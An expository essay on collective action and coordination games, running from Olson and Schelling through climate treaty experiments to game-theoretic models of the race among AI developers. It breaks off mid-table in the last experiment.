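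The most influential use of Olson's theory concerns policies that bring large gains to a few people and small losses to many. Esteban and Ray quote an earlier version of the argument by the economist Vilfredo Pareto, in which a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person. The person who gains will work hard for the measure, while the others will hardly resist losing one franc each.

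A measure that benefits a few firms at the expense of many consumers can pass even when the losses exceed the gains. Suppose a tariff costs 100 million consumers $10 each, or $1 billion in all, and brings five firms $120 million each, or $600 million. If a lobbying campaign costs $20 million, any of the five firms would gain by paying for it alone. A consumer who spent an hour writing to a legislator would probably give up more than $10 worth of time, with almost no chance of changing the result.

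As evidence, Olson cited an index of American lobbying from the late 1940s, in which 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. Many business groups were small, and of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. A count of organisations is a poor measure of power, since an economy with many industries will have many trade associations whether or not they achieve anything. But these figures fit the prediction that small groups organise more easily.

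The theory also implies that business as a whole is a latent group, with the same difficulties in organising as any other. A few very large companies provided most of the money for the National Association of Manufacturers, which spent up to $5.5 million a year on politics. Particular industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, while business in general failed to stop the growth of welfare programmes and progressive taxation.

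The dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) observes that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them, and no country where the unemployed are organised. Olson argued that selective incentives are easier to find for people who are already established. Doctors can make membership a condition of professional advantages, but the unemployed have no workplace to picket and no work to withhold. Collective action therefore tends to favour those who are already well placed.

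Large groups have votes, which they can use with little organisation. A party can win over pensioners or parents by promising them something, even if none of them has ever paid dues to a lobby. Concentrated interests may also oppose one another. American sugar growers benefit from a programme that keeps sugar prices high, but the confectionery and soft-drink companies that pay those prices are also few and large. The Senate voted to keep the programme in 2013, but an observer could not have predicted which side would win from the size of the two groups.

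## When is the problem one of coordination instead of temptation?

Olson's free-riders would rather keep their money whatever the others do. But some groups get a poor result even though no member wants to free-ride, because each is unsure what the others will do. Schelling began with the simplest case, in which two people want exactly the same outcome but can't talk to each other.

### Grand Central Station at noon

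Suppose two people have to meet in New York on a certain day, and neither knows where or when the other will turn up. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) tried this puzzle on an admittedly unscientific sample of a few dozen people. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central.

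In the other puzzles, too, people won only if their answers matched:

| Task | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 in each | 36 of 41 |
| Write any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name a sum of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |

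Two people who ticked squares at random would match one time in sixteen. Any two of these respondents had a better than one-in-three chance.

Such answers are *focal points*, solutions that stand out enough that each person expects the other to expect them. It helps if only one option stands out. One of Schelling's maps had many crossroads but only one house. Eleven people chose the house and would have met there, while four chose different crossroads and would have met no one. Focal points also depend on what people know about each other and their surroundings. In an interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Schelling recalled that he and two companions had all thought of a city's main post office as a place to meet. They chose it because general-delivery mail arrives there, but few travellers would think of it now.

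A focal point can also settle a dispute, though not always fairly. In one version of the map puzzle, two parachutists had to meet and both disliked walking. Only one of them knew where the other had landed. Nearly everyone in that role walked the whole way, and most people in the other role stayed put. Schelling wanted to understand how enemies in a war could settle on limits without negotiating. A conspicuous limit may hold even if it favours one side, because the other side can't expect agreement on anything else.

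### Why hockey players went bareheaded

In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a blow with a hockey stick. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes a player who told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". The player thought that if the league insisted, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind.

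Some players believed that a helmet made them less effective. If going without one is an advantage whatever the others wear, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Other players feared ridicule. If a player only dislikes being the odd one out, he will happily wear a helmet once the rest do, and the players are in a stag hunt.

Schelling drew a graph to tell such cases apart. The horizontal axis shows how many of the *other* people choose restraint, which here means wearing a helmet. One curve shows what a person gets by joining them, and a second shows what they get by not joining. At any point, the higher curve marks the better choice.

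In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, the curve for the unrestrained is higher everywhere. Both curves rise to the right because everyone benefits from other people's restraint. The right end of the lower curve is above the left end of the upper one, so everyone is better off if all restrain themselves than if nobody does.

For example, suppose there are 101 people, and *x* is the number of others who restrain themselves. A restrained person gets *x* points and an unrestrained person gets *x* + 50.

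| People restraining themselves | Each restrained person gets | Each unrestrained person gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 51 |
| 51 | 50 | 101 |
| 52 | 51 | 102 |
| 100 | 99 | 150 |
| 101 | 100 | – |

A person who shows restraint loses 50 points and gives one point to each of the other 100, so the group's total rises by 50. But nobody gains by being the first to show restraint.

Schelling used the letter *k* for the size of the smallest coalition that gains by restraint even if nobody else joins. Each member of a coalition of *m* people has *m* − 1 restrained companions and so gets *m* − 1 points. That first exceeds the original 50 points when the coalition has 52 members, so *k* is 52.

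A coalition of 52 is still fragile. Its members get 51 points each, while the 49 people outside get 102. A member who quits gets 101, provided the other 51 keep cooperating. If they agree beforehand that the deal lapses as soon as anyone leaves, a quitter gets 50, one point less than by staying.

The outsiders have no reason to join, since they would drop from 102 points to 100 even if they all joined together. The coalition could threaten to disband unless they join. If it disbanded, each outsider would lose 52 points and each member only one, so the outsiders would have good reason to take the threat seriously.

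How *k* changes as newcomers arrive depends on the problem. If a group of shipowners pays for a lighthouse, the number needed to share the cost stays the same however many others use the light. When the problem is crowding, *k* can rise with the number of users. In one of Schelling's examples, a harbour clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once, and each member of a coalition agrees to operate only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 have to join to prevent clogging, so that 30 of their ships operate at any time alongside the other ten. With 120 owners, all of them have to join.

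### When the curves cross

Small changes to the payoffs can make the curves cross. In the table below, *x* is again the number of others, out of 100, who restrain themselves.

| A restrained person gets | An unrestrained person gets | Where people settle | If everyone restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | *x* + 50 | Nobody restrains, 50 each | 100 each |
| *x* | 50 + *x*/4 | Nobody restrains, 50 each, or everybody does, 100 each | 100 each |
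| 25 + *x*/2 | *x* | About half restrain, about 50 each | 75 each |

The second row is a stag hunt with many players. Its curves cross at about 67, which is the tipping point. Once 68 people restrain themselves, none of them gains by leaving and everyone outside gains by joining, so the rest join without pressure. Below that number, people quit until nobody is restraining themselves. Members of a coalition of 52 to 67 people are better off than if nobody restrained themselves, but each would gain by quitting.

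In the third row the curves cross the other way, as in chicken. Restraint is the better choice for each person when few others practise it, but not when many do. About half of the people therefore end up restraining themselves, and everyone gets about 50 points, although they would each get 75 if everyone showed restraint.

The same payoffs can also produce different games depending on the group's size. With 61 people, the payoffs in the second row create a prisoner's dilemma, because there are too few others for anyone to reach the tipping point. With 41 people, each person would get only 40 points even if everyone showed restraint, so the group has nothing to gain from restraint.

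People usually differ in how many others must act before they will. Suppose that among 100 hockey players, 20 wear a helmet regardless, 20 more wear one once 20 players do, and another 20 once 40 do, but the last 40 wait for 70. Helmets spread to 60 players and stop. If ten of the holdouts change their minds after an injury like Green's, the remaining 30 follow. An observer who saw only the final numbers might think the players had become much more cautious, when only ten had changed their preferences.

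Schelling concluded that the prisoner's dilemma is not very special when many people are involved, since several other patterns of payoffs also leave everyone worse off than they need be. He thought it more useful to ask whether the better outcome would sustain itself once people expected it. If it would, announcing it to everyone at the same time may be enough. Otherwise the group needs coercion, an enforceable contract or some way to make each person's choice depend on the others'.

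A rule can also change the payoffs just by existing. A hockey player who chose to wear a helmet might look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing one that the league requires.

### How much trust a stag hunt needs

Suppose only two farms share the lake where one unfiltered farm spreads a disease that kills every fish. Each earns $700 if both filter. An owner who filters alone loses $300, and an owner who unplugs the filter earns nothing whatever the other does. If each expects the other to unplug, both unplug, though neither is greedy or confused. Both turn out to be right about the other, so the experience gives them no reason to change their minds.

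If *p* is the chance that the other owner filters, an owner who filters can expect 700*p* − 300(1 − *p*), or 1,000*p* − 300 dollars. Filtering is worthwhile if *p* is at least 30%. Game theorists call a choice *risk dominant* if it is the better one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option. Filtering is risk dominant here, since the threshold is below 50%. If a filter cost $600, an owner would need to be at least 60% sure that the other would filter, and unplugging would be risk dominant, although each would still earn $400 if both filtered.

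With more farms, each owner has to trust all the others to filter. If a filter costs $300 and the owners decide independently, each of the others has to be about 87% likely to filter for filtering to be worthwhile when there are ten farms, and about 99.9% likely when there are a thousand.

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines eight earlier experiments in which 970 people played two-person stag hunts without talking. In two versions of the game, cooperation was risk dominant, and most people were cooperating by the eighth round. In the other versions, the share cooperating ranged from none to 90%. The paper also reports a larger new experiment, in which risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to cooperate. How reliable a partner had to be for cooperation to be worthwhile was a better predictor,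 and people cooperated more when the partner could be less reliable. People's general attitude to risk made no difference.

Punishment adds little in a stag hunt once both sides cooperate, because an owner who unplugs already loses $700. The players need assurance in both directions, since an owner who trusts his neighbour may still unplug if the neighbour seems not to trust him.

A promise is sometimes enough. On this lake, an owner who plans to unplug earns nothing whatever others do, so they have no reason to lie about it. But in many stag hunts T is greater than P, so a player who intends to defect gains if the other cooperates. That player would promise to cooperate anyway, so it helps to be able to check whether promises are kept.

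Schelling gives the example of people who would carry a weapon if everyone else did but would rather all went unarmed. If weapons are easy to hide, people can't tell whether others are armed. A hidden weapon may also be more useful than a visible one, which could turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling thought reliable checks for weapons could help even where nobody could ban the weapons, and raised the same question about nuclear weapons.

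### Seven levels of effort

The difficulty of trusting many people at once is clearest in an experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991) gives a full account of it in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Groups of 14 to 16 students in Texas each chose a level of effort from 1 to 7, without talking. In each round a student earned, in cents,

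60 + 20 × (the lowest effort in the group) − 10 × (the student's own effort).

If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Every level was an equilibrium if all the students chose it, because working harder than the others wasted effort and working less hard lowered everyone's earnings. After each round, the students learned the group's lowest effort.

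| Version | What most students came to choose |
|---|---|
| Groups of 14–16 | Lowest effort (72% within ten rounds) |
| Effort costs nothing | Highest effort (96% by the fifth round) |
| Effort costs 10 cents a level again | Lowest effort (84% within five rounds) |
| The same pair throughout | Highest effort (90% within seven rounds) |
| A new partner each round | No clear trend |

The students in large groups understood the game, since they chose the highest effort when it cost them nothing. They had reason to fear that someone else would choose a lower effort. If the only choices are 1 and 7, choosing 7 is worthwhile when there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will choose it too. A player in a pair therefore needs to be 50% sure of one person, while a player in a group of 16 needs to be about 95% sure of each of the other 15.

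In pairs that stayed together, one partner could also choose a high effort, accept a loss for a round or two and wait for the other to follow. In a large group, this works only if every low-effort member follows.

The three economists also tried a version in which pay depended on the median effort of a group of nine, so that one member's low effort could not hold back the rest. Nearly all of these groups settled at their first-round median, so their early choices determined whether the result was good or mediocre.

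Economists disagree about how common coordination failures are outside the laboratory. In most real groups, people can talk to each other, and in many they can see who is holding the group back.

### When a known disaster holds a group together

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) gave groups a chance to talk and a strong reason to cooperate. They had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game once in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each student lost €15. Before buying, everyone proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, though neither was binding. The students did not know the experiment was about the climate.

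Without the threat of the €15 loss, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheap chip returns half its price to the buyer and five times its price to the group. The threat creates a second equilibrium in which each student buys 15 chips, because a student who bought one fewer would save €1 and lose €15. Everyone buying nothing remains an equilibrium, because no student could reach 150 chips alone.

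In other versions, a spinning wheel set the loss (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips) or both, after the students had bought their chips.

| What students knew in advance | Average pledge | Average purchase | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

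When students knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as much as they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, one person broke a pledge. When students did not know the threshold, they made slightly larger pledges, and at least three-quarters broke them.

Uncertainty about the threshold made such a difference because it brought back the temptation to leave the cost to others, even though the possible loss was as large as before. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. The chip also pays each student €0.05, as before. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 but returns only €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group as a whole. If all ten students bought 20 chips, they would end with €30 each, against €16 if nobody bought any.

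Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect, because the last chip needed to prevent the loss is still worth buying as long as the expected loss is large.

A narrow range of uncertainty should also do little harm. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *W* chips wide, one more chip within that range is worth 15/*W* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That covers the €1 price only if *W* is less than about 16. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a later paper by Barrett and Dannenberg, derived a similar dividing line and confirmed by experiment that behaviour changes sharply around it.

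Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when a threshold is known and the cost of avoiding it is low enough, a treaty needs no other penalty, because the threat of catastrophe enforces it. Better measurement of a danger can therefore sometimes replace a sanction, provided the remaining uncertainty is small. For the climate it is probably too large, because both the dangerous temperature and the emissions that would lead to it are uncertain. Even so, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups with no threshold.

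In one respect, the problem was easier in the experiment than it is for governments. All ten students had the same money and faced the same loss, so 15 chips each was an obvious focal point. Countries differ in wealth and in what they stand to lose, so they have no such obvious way to share the burden.

### The trade ban that protected the ozone layer

If no such penalty exists naturally, a treaty can create one. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields all countries from ultraviolet light whether or not they help to protect it. Its members agreed not to trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. *An International Climate Success Story*, from the Climate Leadership Council, an advocacy group, credits this ban with removing the competitive advantage of staying out. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*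 (2023), a note on the negotiations for a plastics treaty, says such rules are meant to give countries a reason to join and to stop outsiders from free-riding.

Suppose the 101 people in the example are countries, and each member's refusal to trade takes one point from every outsider. A member still gets *x*, but an outsider now gets 50 instead of *x* + 50. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because joining pays once 51 others have joined, and after that nobody wants to leave.

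The ban may hurt members too. If each member loses half a point for every country left outside, a country gains by joining only once 67 others have joined, so the first members need some assurance that more will follow. The Montreal Protocol provided some by taking effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Once every country has joined, the ban applies to nobody, so members lose nothing from it.

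The Montreal Protocol became the first treaty in United Nations history that every state ratified, according to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the high participation to the trade restrictions. That is plausible, but the treaty had other advantages. Chemical companies developed substitutes, poorer members received financial aid, and rich countries expected their own cuts to reduce skin cancers. Because so few countries stayed out for long, it is hard to say how much the trade restrictions achieved by themselves.

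Another way to create a tipping point is to set a technical standard that becomes more useful as more countries adopt it. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of MARPOL, a treaty that reduced oil pollution from tankers by setting such standards. As more countries require the standard, tankers that don't meet it lose access to more ports.

Trade bans are harder to apply to greenhouse gases because nearly everything that countries make and sell produces them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Countries that threaten to stop most trade with a large economy would lose a great deal by carrying out the threat, and its government knows this. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found in the laboratory that linking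 trade to a public good could help or hurt, depending on how much players stood to gain from each. If the link fails to secure cooperation, players may lose the benefits of trade without getting the public good.

Groups may also be slow to choose a game that would suit them better. Barrett and Dannenberg (2017), in *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, let groups choose between a prisoner's dilemma and a game with a tipping point. The best possible result was higher in the dilemma, but only in the tipping game could a good result sustain itself. Many groups kept choosing the dilemma and did worse than those that eventually switched.

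## Is the race among AI developers a prisoner's dilemma?

People who believe that AI developers cannot slow down usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not they use the name. Suppose two rival countries or companies could each build an AI system far more capable than any person. Whoever builds it first gains wealth and power, perhaps enough to dominate everyone else. If the rival is rushing, a developer that takes its time gives up the prize and hardly reduces the risk of disaster. If the rival is taking its time, a developer that rushes will probably win. So both rush, and each has the same chance of winning as if both had taken their time, but a greater chance of disaster.

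The argument is hard to dismiss because it works even if everyone involved is sensible and worried. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of its use. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant thinking) until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a pause by one side would "hand an enormous advantage to China", where the head of Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

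That reply shows only that pausing alone is a bad idea, which is also true in a stag hunt. Most of the disagreement is about whether each side would still want to rush if it were sure the other would not, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the first formal model of the race in 2016. According to Roussel and colleagues, competition in that model leads teams to skimp on safety, and knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied developers who work *s* times as fast if they skip safety precautions but may lose everything in a setback. When the final prize is large and near, they found a dilemma only if the chance of a setback is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 33% to 78% when *s* is 1.5. Below that range, everyone does better if all skip the precautions.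 Above it, developers come to take precautions without outside pressure, at least when there are only two.

### Two countries and one prize

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents the model that fits the popular argument most closely. In the model, exactly one of two countries will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

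The country that arrives first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. At equal speed each has a 50% chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for the danger from accidents, misuse or conflict. The four payoffs are therefore:

T = (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*

R = (*A* + *B*)/2

P = (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c*

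S = *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*

Subtracting R from T shows what a country gains by accelerating while the other does not. It is a better chance of the prize, worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), minus the cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

**(0.5 − _x_)(_A_ − _B_) > _c_,**

and a stag hunt if *c* is the larger.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. The better chance of winning is then worth 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 points.

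| Cost of haste (*c*) | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 5.6 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 | Stag hunt |

Once one country has accelerated, both will bear *c* whatever the other does. The other country then gains 1.6 points by accelerating too, however dangerous haste is. In this model, fear of a disaster can therefore deter a country from accelerating first but not from following.

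In a stag hunt just above the threshold, where two governments have only just come to see the danger as greater than the prize, each would also need to be almost certain that the other will hold back. Holding back is worthwhile only if the chance that the other country will do the same is at least 1.6/*c*. That is 80% when *c* is 2, 50% when it is 3.2 and 10% when it is 16.

The inequality also suggests a remedy that does not depend on fear, which is for the winner to share the prize. If *c* is 1 and the winner has to give 2 of its 10 points to the loser, the gap between first and second place falls from 8 to 4. The better chance of winning is then worth only 0.8 points, which is less than *c*, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after becoming powerful enough to break it.

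Some people hope that faster progress would benefit everyone by bringing cures and economic growth sooner. If those benefits outweigh the danger, *c* is negative and each country would rather both race than both hold back, which makes the game a deadlock. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative cost implausible for AGI, but a developer who expects large benefits and little danger may see the race this way.

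### When the second racer adds to the danger

RAND's model has the same *c* whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this among their assumptions and note that changing it would change the game, but they do not work out how. It takes only a little algebra. Let the first country to accelerate add a cost *c*₁ and the second a further cost *c*₂, with both countries bearing each cost. A country whose rival is holding back now compares 1.6 with *c*₁, and a country whose rival has accelerated compares 1.6 with *c*₂. The two comparisons can produce four different games:

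| *c*₁ | *c*₂ | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 4 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 1 | 5.6 | 6 | 3 | 2.4 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 2 | 6.6 | 6 | 3 | 3.4 | Chicken |
| 2 | 2 | 5.6 | 6 | 2 | 2.4 | Harmony (no dilemma) |

The race is a stag hunt only if the first country to rush adds most of the risk. That could be true if a single uncontrolled system were enough to ruin everyone. But if both projects will be finished and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the first adds ten percentage points of risk and the second adds nine. These increases are nearly equal, so the countries are usually in either a prisoner's dilemma or no dilemma.

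The second country to rush might add more danger than the first if a careful developer can protect the world from a careless one, for example by building defences. When the careful developer starts rushing too, that protection disappears. The race is then a game of chicken, and a public promise to go slowly may encourage the rival to speed up. Abraham and colleagues call chicken generally unrealistic for AGI. But their model keeps *c* fixed, and with a fixed *c*, chicken arises only under odd conditions, such as the slower country being more likely to win.

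### Building it or leaving it alone

In RAND's model, somebody always builds AGI, and the countries choose only how fast. The choice looks different if they can also decide not to build superintelligence. Suppose the first system built has a chance *p* of escaping human control and dooming everyone. Let *W* be the value of winning, *L* the value of losing to a rival whose system stays under control, and *D*, a negative number, the value of doom. If nobody builds, both sides get zero.

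A side that builds alone can expect (1 − *p*)*W* − *p*|*D*|. That is less than zero, so it would rather nobody built, when

**_p_ > _W_/(_W_ + |_D_|).**

If the other side is going to build anyway, joining the race is still better than staying out, because it gives a 50% chance of winning and leaves *p* unchanged. So if losing is as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

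| How bad doom is, compared with how good winning is | Chance of doom above which the race is a stag hunt |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |

If doom includes human extinction, treating it as nine times as bad as winning is good seems modest. At that ratio, people who put the chance of doom above 10% would have no reason to build if their rival was sure to refrain. In a treaty between two such sides, inspections to confirm that each was refraining would matter more than penalties.

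The threshold does not depend on *L*, although the fear of losing to a hostile rival is the usual reason given for racing. That fear does make cooperation harder, because each side needs more trust in the other before it holds back. Suppose winning is worth 10, doom is worth −90 and *p* is 20%. If losing is worth −10, a side should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If losing is worth −50, the race is still a stag hunt, but the side has to be at least 71% sure.

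One of several objections to this argument is that the prize is larger than it looks. The winner might shape the whole future according to their own values, and superintelligence might let an ageing leader who would otherwise die soon live for a very long time. The people who decide may not weigh outcomes as a philosopher would, so their ratio could be far below nine.

Another objection is that losing may not be so bad, especially to a rival with similar values. Suppose losing is worth half as much as winning, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If *p* is below about 8%, each side would rather have both race than have both leave superintelligence alone, so the game is a deadlock. It is a prisoner's dilemma only if *p* is between about 8% and 10%.

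The argument also assumes that only the first system could escape control. If a second system could too, the side that builds second adds to the danger, as in the extension of RAND's model. With the same ratio of nine, and with losing as bad as winning is good, the game is then a stag hunt only if each system's chance of escaping control is between 10% and 11%. Above that range, each side does better to refrain even if the other builds.

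### The case for racing and the replies to it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the arguments for racing before rejecting them. Supporters of racing argue that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who controls it, and that some other country is racing or soon will be. They add that it is better to have the benefits of AGI early than late, and that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to make them safe. They also think AI might speed up AI research so much that a small lead would become a decisive one.

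Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this case as a prisoner's dilemma and then revise the payoffs in three steps. Only the order of the numbers in each row matters.

| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than supporters think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

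To support the first step, they argue that making AI do what its developers intend would remove only one of several dangers. The people in control could still misuse it, and a rival that feared domination might start a war to prevent it. Laws and institutions adapt slowly, and better AI can only partly speed them up. Racing also undermines safety research, because a test showing that a system is dangerous is of little use to a developer that cannot stop without falling behind.

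On the second step, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that dominance may require a wide lead, which could be hard to keep. Rivals can steal a model or train their own on its outputs, and a desperate government might sabotage or bomb a data centre. These are good reasons to doubt that the winner would take everything, though they accept that these are not conclusive.

The last step, which turns the game into a stag hunt, is the weakest of the three. Part of the extra value of cooperation comes from agreements that countries can verify and enforce, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves note that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. If mutual restraint needs enforcement to be attractive, the countries may have started in a prisoner's dilemma.

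However, their conclusion does not need this step. They lower the payoff for racing together (P) because haste is dangerous, but not the payoff for racing alone (T), even though a country that rushes alone also runs much of that danger. If T also loses one point for this reason, as P did, it falls to 2 after the second step. R is still 3, so the game is already a stag hunt.

They do not say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They argue instead that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to follow. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and talented people still moved between the leading companies and countries.

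In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also describe the race as a stag hunt. According to Roussel and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman argue that racing makes catastrophes such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI so much more likely that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy.

Roussel and colleagues built a model of their own in which one country can be ahead. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses is slower but completely safe. The main variable is how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is. If the loser gets nothing and speed matters a lot, their formulas give the following results for two evenly matched countries:

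| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with how good a safe win is | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Stag hunt |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

The incentives change when one country has a large lead. Suppose that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and that the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries went at the same pace. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, so the laggard races. The leader still does better to pause, because it keeps a 62% chance of a safe win. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". Reassurance from the leader would not help, because the laggard already expects the leader to pause and needs some other reason to do the same.

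Roussel and colleagues present the model as support for a moratorium, but the model's "pause" falls short of one, because one country still wins at the safer pace. A leader with an 88% chance of winning would give up much more under a moratorium that nobody wins. They also argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. This is evidence of concern, but it does not show that any government would give up a lead.

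### Rivals who disagree about the danger

The players' choices depend on how dangerous they believe haste to be, and they may disagree. In RAND's example, where the threshold is 1.6, suppose one country estimates the harm from haste at 2 points and the other at 1. By their own estimates, the first country is in a stag hunt and the second is in a prisoner's dilemma. The second accelerates whatever it expects the first to do. The first would hold back if it expected the second to do the same, but it can see that the second will accelerate. It therefore accelerates too, because it expects 4 points from racing and only 2.4 from being left behind.

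The more optimistic country has in effect decided for both, and a promise from the cautious country would not change that. Evidence of danger might help if the optimistic country trusted it, which is an argument for tests that both countries run or observe.

Two countries can also agree about the danger without knowing that they agree. If both rate the danger at 2 but each thinks the other rates it at 1, both accelerate. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

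Roussel and colleagues cite data on more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, building superintelligence changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk reaches 10%. Researchers on either side of that threshold would therefore disagree about which game the developers were playing, even if they agreed about everything else.

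The difficulty grows with the number of developers, because one that judges the danger to be below the threshold may be enough to start the others racing. If there are ten, and each independently has a 90% chance of judging the danger to be above the threshold, the chance that all ten will is only 35%.

Companies may also be in a different game from their governments. A company that considers only its own losses ignores most of the damage that a serious accident would do to the public, so its *c* is smaller than that of a government, which has to deal with the damage. Two companies could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma over such accidents while their governments are in a stag hunt. The difference in *c* should be smaller for human extinction, which would also kill a company's owners.

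### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a small online version of the race to see how people respond to different risks. They analysed the choices of 338 people, paired as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

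Players also earned a few points in each round. Two safe players got 1 each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. A single round is a deadlock, because unsafe play earns more whatever the other player does, and both players prefer mutual unsafe play to mutual safe play.

At the end of the race, a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

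An average race lasts nine rounds, so two players who are always safe can expect 50 + 9, or 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 50 + 18, or 68 points, multiplied by the chance of no setback. Safe play is better for the pair only if the maximum risk is above about 13%. If players could choose only between always safe and always unsafe, the three groups would have faced these games:

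| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | 64% |
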